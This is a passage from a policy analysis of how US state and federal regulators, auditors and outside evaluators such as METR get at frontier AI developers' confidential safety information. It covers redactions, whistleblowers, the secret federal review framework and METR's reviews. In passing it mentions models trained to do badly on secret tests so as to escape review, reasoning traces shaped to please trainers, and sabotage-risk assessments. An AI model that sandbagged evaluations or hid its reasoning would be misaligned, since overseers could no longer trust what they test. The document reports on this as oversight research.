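The legislature had considered giving regulators much more access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 11, would have let them see the report "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", which would generally have let them read trade secrets. The next amendment replaced this with the present wording, allowed developers to restrict how auditors work, and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028. The narrower access was therefore probably deliberate.

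Regulators could still receive an unredacted report. A developer might volunteer it, or the attorney general might obtain it through an investigation or lawsuit. The act exempts any unredacted copy "in the possession of" the agency or attorney general from public-records requests, which implies that they can hold one. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

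### What the auditor may read, and how

The auditor has the access that the regulators lack. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of all the documents it published under the act. For example, if the developer redacted the score at which it would refuse to release a model, the auditor could read that score and check whether the developer stuck to it.

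To protect its secrets, its security or the public, the developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and accept confidentiality terms. It may also restrict taking notes, making copies, and keeping or removing material. These terms are stricter than most NDAs, under which the recipient can take a document away and is trusted to protect it.

A complete ban on notes would make a serious audit very difficult. The auditor has to follow generally accepted auditing standards and explain its methods, the information it reviewed, and any material departures from the rules, which would be hard to do from memory after reading hundreds of pages of test results. The public-records exemption also covers an auditor's notes and work papers if they reach the state, which suggests that the legislature expected some note-taking. A reasonable compromise would be to let the auditor take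 notes on a computer that stays in the developer's office, and to check the notes for trade secrets before they leave.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified candidates, because traditional auditors may know little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the developers.

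### Who checks the redactions

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) criticised bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan for letting developers redact trade secrets without any procedure for checking their claims. One danger is that a lawful redaction could hide something the public needs. For example, a developer might invent a cheap and effective test for dangerous abilities that a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could then redact the whole method, and nobody outside the company could judge whether the test was any good.

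The other danger is that developers will label too much information a trade secret. The legal definition is broad, and often only a court case settles whether something qualifies. Until then, a company can call an embarrassing test result a trade secret at little risk.

The first of Hattingh's two proposed remedies is a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or the developer's plans for managing them. It could still redact the information for another reason, such as public safety. In the nerve-agent example, the test questions would stay hidden, but the developer would probably have to publish the score for refusing release.

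The second remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the attorney general for review. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redactions or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a revised document. Hattingh points to similar procedures for hazardous chemicals under federal law and for fracking in several states. Under the federal law, members of the public can also petition for a challenge.

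None of the three states adopted either remedy. The New York and Illinois bills that Hattingh reviewed would have let each state's attorney general request unredacted safety plans, but neither New York's amended act nor the Illinois act includes that right. New York's new office may, however, consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

The Illinois audit partly provides the second remedy. The auditor must check compliance with the redaction rule, so someone outside the company will compare the published text with the original. But the auditor can only report a bad redaction, not order the developer to reverse it. Hattingh doubted that auditors would have the interest or expertise to settle disputed trade-secret claims, and the final act does not resolve that doubt. The developer may also redact the auditor's report, though it would struggle to justify treating a simple finding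 that a redaction was unnecessary as a trade secret.

Hattingh considers the public-interest exception the more important remedy, partly because companies that have always been allowed secrecy could later argue that forced disclosure takes their property. The procedure seems more valuable in the short run, because without it the developer would decide for itself whether the exception applied. Hattingh accepts that the developer's redactions might then hardly change.

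Both remedies are also weak because a developer can leave a fact out instead of redacting it. California's framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the risk assessments only have to appear in summary. A developer that never mentions its release threshold therefore has no redaction to explain. Tougher checks on redactions could lead to vaguer documents. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, which gives the state's attorney general at least some basis for objecting to a vague framework.

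### Employees who report dangers

An employee who has read the original document can tell officials what was redacted. In California, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers or violations, or make or enforce a contract that prevents such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. An NDA would not stop a safety researcher from telling the attorney general that a redacted passage described a dangerous test result and contained no trade secret.

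SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. Covered employees are protected when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate the problem. The protection does not extend to reports to journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though an employee may know that the company's latest summary to that office was misleading.

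An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover legal fees. The employee must show that reporting the danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way regardless. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates. They must inform officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report.

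California's SB 53 already had this internal channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents it as an Illinois improvement. Illinois does go further by letting covered employees report directly to the emergency agency, which receives the internal-use summaries. It also amended its Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. The new clause names no recipient, so it could arguably protect someone who goes to a newspaper. However, it only prohibits retaliation, and it doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that the law permits.

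The Illinois act also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about something else. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. Until one does, or the legislature corrects the section number, employees can't be completely sure that their reports will stay confidential.

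New York's act has no whistleblower rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so employees there depend on other laws. The Illinois act bans contracts that silence the developer's employees, but it expressly allows the developer to impose confidentiality terms on the auditor. An auditor who discovers an urgent danger could put it in the report, but the developer receives the report first and has 30 days to pass on a redacted copy. Before starting work, an auditor should therefore ask for a contract term that allows it to warn the authorities.

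### California's first year

Some of what developers do under SB 53 is easy to observe because they post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites. They should explain each redaction, so a researcher could count the redactions and compare the reasons. According to Crowell & Moring, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, and designed it to meet all three states' requirements. Penalties would also be visible, because only the attorney general can seek one, and only through a civil action. The law firms' reviews from July 2026 mention no California penalty or disputed redaction, but the firms wrote them to explain the Illinois act and might not have listed one.

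The confidential filings are much harder to track. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on disclosures by employees. Both reports will contain only anonymous, combined information. Neither has to cover the internal-use summaries, so outsiders may never learn how many the office received or whether a developer missed a quarterly filing.

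Even the anonymity may be hard to maintain. Crowell & Moring put the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold at only a handful in mid-2026, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027. If the first report describes a single incident in any detail, readers may be able to guess which company it came from. That risk gives the office a reason to describe the incident as briefly as possible.

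## The US federal government: early access to models under unpublished rules

Federal officials can often test models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, whereas regulators in California, New York and Illinois mostly read what developers write about their models. Since August 2026, a written framework has covered the most capable models, but the White House has shown it only to selected AI companies.

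### From two agreements to an executive order

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public reporting on the tests and left out other leading developers.

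The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk, the center renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, then announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

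By then the White House was drafting an executive order. Mondaq traces the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. ITPro reports that a leaked draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, but some companies wanted 14 days.

President Trump settled on an early-access period of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to attack and defend computer systems. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

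Under the order, the 30 days run up to the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that receive it early so that they can strengthen their defences. Press reports often describe the 30 days incorrectly as the month before public release. If the government took all 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

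Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led the company to suspend its two most advanced models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which the non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the framework. OpenAI also limited the release of new models at the government's request. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that developers probably calculated that resisting would harm them more than complying. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to take part in the framework, even if it is formally voluntary.

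### What developers hand over

Under the CAISI agreements, developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers need these versions because they can't measure how well a model writes attack code if it refuses to write any. A leak of such a version would also be more dangerous than a leak of the one customers use.

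The executive order likewise concerns access to models and lists no documents that developers must provide with them. It doesn't specify whether officials receive a copy of the weights or only a connection to the developer's computers, so American officials face the same choice as the European Commission. Having their own copy would let them keep their tests secret from the developer, but someone could steal it.

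Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the text, reports that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release instead of early versions. Employees would have limited access during the review, but Axios does not specify whose employees. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would limit internal use of an unreleased model, whereas the state laws only require developers to assess and summarise that use.

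Companies have also given confidential lists of their customers to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy. The office revealed this when it explained why it would not release the names of trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attempts to make models misbehave.

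The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were responsible for designing the framework, in consultation with NIST and the White House. Axios reports that officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews. This brings in expertise that no single agency has, but gives more people access to the material. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers.

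### What protects the material from disclosure

The order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections but doesn't specify them. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer whose secrets leaked from an agency would therefore have to rely on its own agreement with the government or on other laws. The Trade Secrets Act, for example, makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without legal authority.

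The other threat to confidentiality is a lawful request. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the government.

The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the food-stamp programme. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and the newspaper won under that test. The Supreme Court rejected the test by six votes to three. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually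 keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

Suppose a developer tells CAISI how much compute it used to train a model. Under the old test, the agency would have needed evidence that the figure would help competitors in order to withhold it. Now it can cite the fact that the developer usually keeps such figures private and the agreement's promise of confidentiality. That argument would hardly work for AI21 Labs' 2024 figure, which the company published. The exemption depends on a company's conduct, unlike California's blanket exemption for summaries of internal use.

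*Argus Leader* leaves some disputes open. Since 2016, FOIA has also required agencies to foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, and judges have differed over how much proof of commercial harm this requires. Exemption 4 also fits the government's own findings poorly. If NSA staff discover that a model can break into a simulated power company, the agency has produced that information itself. Passages that reveal the model's design might still qualify, but the agency would probably rely on the national security exemption.

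### Rules that only some companies have read

In the EU and the three states, outsiders can read the rules even when they can't read what developers file. A start-up can look up the AI Office's powers or the contents of a California framework before it trains a model. Under the federal framework, by contrast, the government keeps secret a document that it wrote itself.

The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On August 4, officials went through the final text with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told the companies the government would not publish the text, but that they planned a public event to promote it.

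Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still evolving, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a column in Semafor, defends the secrecy more fully. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new tools for cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

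Security is a convincing reason to keep the tests secret. A foreign intelligence service that knew which attacks the NSA tries would learn what worries the NSA, and a developer could train its model to do badly on those tests and escape review. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the length of a review or the way to appeal against a decision, because neither would help a hacker. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Mitchell, makes the same distinction between the benchmark and the workings of the programme. The order does too, since it classifies only the benchmarking process. The possibility that the document will change is also a weak reason for secrecy, because governments routinely amend published rules, as the EU did with the AI Act this year.

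Even companies involved in the discussions may not know exactly which models the framework covers. Axios reports that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes openly released models, although Mitchell reports that officials may add them later. A developer close to the frontier therefore can't tell from the definition whether to allow an extra month before launch.

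More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House in September asking for the text of the framework. They argue that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Officials had largely left smaller and open-source companies out of the August preview. Semafor reports industry fears that companies without a briefing will not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. Nolan adds that customers may come to prefer closed models they regard as government-approved, though the order provides for no such approval.

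The size of this advantage is uncertain. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, and open developers avoid the delay. Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, was also at the meeting. The disadvantage would be greatest for a small company about to build its first covered model, because its larger competitors would already know the procedure and the officials, and would have had a chance to influence the text.

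Outsiders have almost no information for judging the reviews. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". That word could describe either a demanding review that led OpenAI to fix serious faults or a brief and friendly one.

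CAISI might have helped, because it used to publish reports on the models it tested. In June, however, administration officials told it to pause those reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the September letter, compares the situation with bank regulation and argues that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation (Rocco, *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). Bank supervisors also keep their examination reports confidential, but they publish the rules, so outsiders at least know what the examiners are supposed to check.

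### Published thresholds and secret tests

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the government has published the technical limits at which a product needs a licence, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An exporter could compare its product with the limit without learning what intelligence agencies could do with the product.

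AI is harder to fit into this scheme because a developer can find out how well a model attacks networks only by testing it, whereas an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key. Training compute is known in advance, so it could serve as a first screen, but De Mooy warns that it measures danger poorly. Developers can stay just below a compute limit, more efficient algorithms make the limit obsolete, and cheap additional training can give a model new abilities.

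The government could combine published criteria with secret tests. It might announce that it wants to see any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any smaller one that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The NSA would then use its secret tests to decide whether the model was covered. A developer planning to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations would know before training to expect a review. A developer with a smaller model would have to test whether it could find and exploit such flaws on its own, and could ask the government about a borderline result, as the order already allows.

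De Mooy also proposes publishing the review procedure. Each review would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would receive written reasons and could appeal to another authority. The criteria for trusted partners would also be public, because about 100 organisations had early access by August under criteria that outsiders had not seen. The public would get yearly figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction.

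If models are released automatically after 30 days, a developer could use up that time by giving testers a faulty connection or answering their questions slowly. The 30 days should therefore start when the testers have working access, and pause while they wait for information the developer has promised. With these changes, the scheme would protect developers from open-ended delay and keep the test questions secret.

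### The government's refusal to release the text

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) objects that officials set up the process without any basis in legislation. The group asked four federal bodies for the framework on August 7, sued them on September 1, and later narrowed its request as part of the lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

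On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four bodies, refused to release any page of the 30 records it had found. It supplied only an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises.

| Records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government communications) |
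| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential commercial information) |

The office claimed Exemption 4 only for the messages, because it had derived the partners' names from developers' confidential customer lists. That is a plausible use of *Argus Leader*, since companies commonly keep such lists private. But a message that clears a partner also records a government decision, and a judge might treat that decision separately from the list. The office could, for example, release the criteria or the number of partners without naming customers. The earliest message dates from June 25, more than a month before the framework, so officials were already clearing partners without finished rules.

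The case for withholding the framework itself looks weaker. According to Protect Democracy's brief, an unnamed White House official told Axios in August that the government need not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. In October, the government claimed that unauthorised disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". These positions are hard to reconcile unless the government classified the document between the two statements or the official was speaking loosely.

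For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a set of rules for reviewing models doesn't obviously qualify. Exemption 5 mostly protects internal advice. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". That is a good argument against a claim that the framework is only deliberation, but a weaker one against the privilege for presidential communications, which the government also claims and which can cover final documents.

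Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. A judge could order the government to release parts of the framework, such as the time limits, while letting it withhold anything that describes the classified tests.

### Sharing the same model with other governments

Another question still unsettled in October was whether developers may show a model to a foreign government while American officials are reviewing it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

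The order's section on early access doesn't mention foreign governments. The most natural reading of its "nondisclosure requirements" is that they protect the developer by binding American officials. But the framework could also forbid the developer, for instance, to reveal that a review is under way or to give anyone else the model first. The British AI Security Institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July, but that was before officials had finished the framework. Altman has since said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere will become more important, which suggests that OpenAI, at least, expects to deal with other governments as well as the American one.

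A US restriction could conflict with a developer's duties in Europe, where the AI Office can demand access to models on the EU market. There might be no conflict if the restriction ended when the developer released the model. If it continued after release, or covered what officials had found during the review, the developer could have to choose between breaking a promise to the US government and risking an EU fine. Only the governments and companies that have read the framework can tell whether it contains such a restriction.

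## Outside evaluators: reading unredacted risk reports and reporting on them

American officials test unreleased models and tell the public almost nothing about the results. Third-party evaluators also see developers' confidential information, but they aim to publish a judgement that other people can use. From 2028, the Illinois auditors will have a legal right to unredacted documents. Other evaluators have mostly needed the developer's consent to read the material and to write about it.

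The most fully documented example is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, checked Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had concluded that the models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low. Both models were already in use, so METR could test Anthropic's reasoning but could not delay their release.

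### What METR read

Anthropic sent its draft risk report to a small team at METR on August 20, 2025, under a mutual NDA, and METR published its review on October 28. The team received the complete draft, along with the redactions and replacement text Anthropic planned for the public version. Anthropic also sent sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its own danger thresholds.

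METR also received a draft review of the same report, written by Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so it could compare its own doubts with those of people inside the company. Anthropic also allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, another evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Without such permission, two evaluators with separate NDAs may be unable to compare findings on the same model.

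At first the team could not discuss the material with the rest of METR. Restricting access this way lowers the risk of a leak but leaves fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. METR's other core staff gained access later in the review.

### The checklist

Evaluators who read an unredacted report can see what the developer removed from the public version, but they still lack any information the developer never included. METR therefore drew up an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions that its assessment would depend on, and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and why. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.

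One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. Others were that METR had all the tools and settings needed to get the model's best performance, and that Anthropic knew of no unusual reason to distrust the test results. A catch-all assumption was that Anthropic had shared everything else a researcher would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. A developer that leaves an awkward, essential fact out of a report can say that it had to be selective, but if it then confirms that it has held back nothing essential, it has made a false statement.

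METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist, since they were the most likely to notice an error. The public can read the checklist's questions but not Anthropic's answers. METR could confirm only that Anthropic had completed the checklist, not which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one conversations. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that person's account and the company's. The two safeguards also conflict, because an employee who reads the company's answers can no longer give an uninfluenced account.

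A single interview is weak evidence. If a fifth of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong, and METR picked interviewees at random, one interview would have a 20% chance of reaching one of them. With *n* interviews the chance is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five and 89% for ten. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, and employees who know of a problem may be the least willing to volunteer.

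### An answer that changed

METR's follow-up questions were more useful than the interview. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people or software can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. The reasoning is less trustworthy if training has rewarded or penalised its content, because the model may learn to write what its trainers like to see. In its checklist answers, Anthropic told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

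Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself, so nothing in the episode suggests that it meant to mislead anyone. More likely, whoever completed the checklist didn't know. Many people work on training a large model, and a company can be wrong about its own product. If METR had received the same file without a chance to ask questions, the wrong answer would probably have stood. The same could happen to a small bank or a rural hospital that gets only a vendor's documents.

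The public also learned the outline of the correction. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but it stated in its review that there had been some training pressure of this kind, and gave this as a reason for disagreeing with part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic later published information about how it had dealt with the problem in Opus 4 and two newer models.

### Four tests for a redaction

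Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions without revealing the redacted material. METR judged the redactions by four tests.

| Test | Question | METR's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much? | Relatively little: details of data filtering, training methods, differences between models, and the state of internal research |
| Justification | Are the published reasons sound? | Yes. The passages could help with misuse or were commercially sensitive |
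| Balance | Do the redactions weigh Anthropic's interests fairly against the public's? | Yes. Publication would have helped transparency or safety little, or done harm |
| Materiality | Do any of the redactions bear on METR's disagreements with the report? | Only the compute estimates and some details about Opus 4.1 mattered to its assessment |

Anthropic marked each redaction in its risk report where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, so readers know that nothing was removed elsewhere. California's SB 53 does not assign anyone outside the company to compare the redacted and unredacted versions.

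For a reader, the most important test of a redaction is whether it is material. Removing one number might change a reader's view of the risk far more than removing ten pages on data filtering. METR thought the public needed to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic added some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 and disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, though it kept the estimate itself confidential.

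Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to match a model's performance using a fixed set of methods. If the developer used three times as much computation as before and its new methods were twice as efficient, effective compute would have grown sixfold. If the methods were actually three times as efficient, it would have grown ninefold. To verify the estimate, an outsider would need records of the computation and of the experiments behind the efficiency figure.

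METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates. Anthropic first gave it a little information about the method, then more, including whether the model's final score on a programming test fitted predictions from early in its training. This let METR check the estimates for consistency, as the EU's AI Office can with the figures on its form. The arrangement is weakest here, because the redaction that mattered to METR's judgement covered numbers that METR had to take largely on trust. METR also had only Anthropic's word that no whistleblower had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage.

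### Anthropic's review of the review

Under the NDA, Anthropic read METR's text before publication. It made no changes and agreed to link to the review as written. METR considered this prior reading reasonable, given how sensitive the material was, and understood that Anthropic would check for leaks rather than approve the conclusions. But this understanding was informal, so if Anthropic had objected to a conclusion by calling the evidence for it confidential, METR would have had little formal basis for disputing the objection.

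The exchange of drafts changed the review much more. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published one lists nine minor and three significant. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its own report, and some of the issues in the published version were new. METR disclosed the totals, so readers can see how much the count changed, but they can't see the earlier criticisms or judge whether Anthropic had answered them. METR reviewed another of Anthropic's sabotage reports, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026.

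OpenAI's standard terms put more of this in writing and favour the company. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which OpenAI published three weeks after METR's review, includes excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. Under one excerpt, an evaluator's own results count as OpenAI's confidential information if the model is still unreleased on the planned publication date, whereas a bank under an ordinary NDA can usually publish what it works out for itself. The evaluator also needs written approval before it publishes any research from the work.

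OpenAI reviews these publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. A review for accuracy can catch mistakes, but it also gives the company a reason to dispute interpretations it dislikes. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, so the evaluator might need permission even to explain what it was not allowed to say. In a third, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years except for trade secrets, but OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

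The same post describes a practice that other developers could copy. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method for estimating how much harm someone could do with its open model, gpt-oss. OpenAI did not have to follow their recommendations, but it published which ones it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the rest.

### The four-company pilot

METR got better terms for its next large exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. METR then wrote a joint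 public report.

None of the four companies had the right to approve the joint report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR could therefore publish a conclusion even if a company objected to it, which earlier agreements had not guaranteed.

Each company could still remove facts about itself or have METR present them without its name. From an anonymous fact, a reader might learn, for example, that one of the four companies checked only a small part of its agents' work, but not which one. That would show that the industry had a problem, but it wouldn't help a bank choose a supplier or a regulator decide whom to question.

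METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. Readers therefore learned less about what was missing than they had from Anthropic's 2025 report, where every redaction was visible.

The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the release of their information. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results withdrew, the public would read about four fairly careful companies and might take them to represent the industry. There is no sign that this happened in METR's pilot, but under the terms the public would not have been told if it had. The right to withdraw also gives a company some leverage over the draft, because a company could pull out entirely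 if the evaluator argues too hard about a redaction.

Without that right, some companies might have refused to take part. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the names of companies that leave confidential but publish how many started. With so few developers at the frontier, though, readers might still guess who had left.

METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as how readily it contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Avoiding comparisons is a greater loss than leaving out claims it couldn't defend, which is ordinary editing. Many customers and regulators would want comparisons most, and a company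 that did well in one would have a reason to keep doing well.

METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public in future. It carried out a second exercise between August and October 2026, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

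### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a different kind of assignment, investigating an incident after it had happened. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their process and findings.

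OpenAI set the period under investigation. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's internal inquiry and plans for fixing the problems. The report is therefore evidence about what the agents did, but it gives the public little evidence about whether OpenAI responded well. OpenAI separately published its own account, which METR did not see in advance and was not asked to confirm.

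The visit was planned for two days at the end of July, and the report would have been worse if the team had been held to that limit. OpenAI invited the team back in early August to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August, when it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because the team had pointed out gaps. As with Anthropic's checklist, some of the best material arrived after the evaluators had said the earlier material was not good enough.

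Three people had six days to read more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. This was too little time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The agreement let the team describe the general scope and terms of its work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name. Readers can still follow the argument, but they have to trust the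 team's reading of what an agent meant when they see only a paraphrase.

The evaluators state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. This statement is useful because an evaluator that signed it falsely would risk its reputation. But it covers only redactions, and the evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's more general comments on the draft. Such changes can make a report less alarming without removing any facts, for example by moving a finding from the first page to an appendix.

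The team also worried that if the report went badly for OpenAI, other developers might be less willing to invite outsiders in after an accident, and it acknowledges that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction. The concern is understandable, since OpenAI could have kept the team out. But readers may have received a slightly gentler account so that developers would keep allowing such investigations. Only requiring developers to admit investigators would remove the problem entirely.

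### The dispute over who decides what to publish

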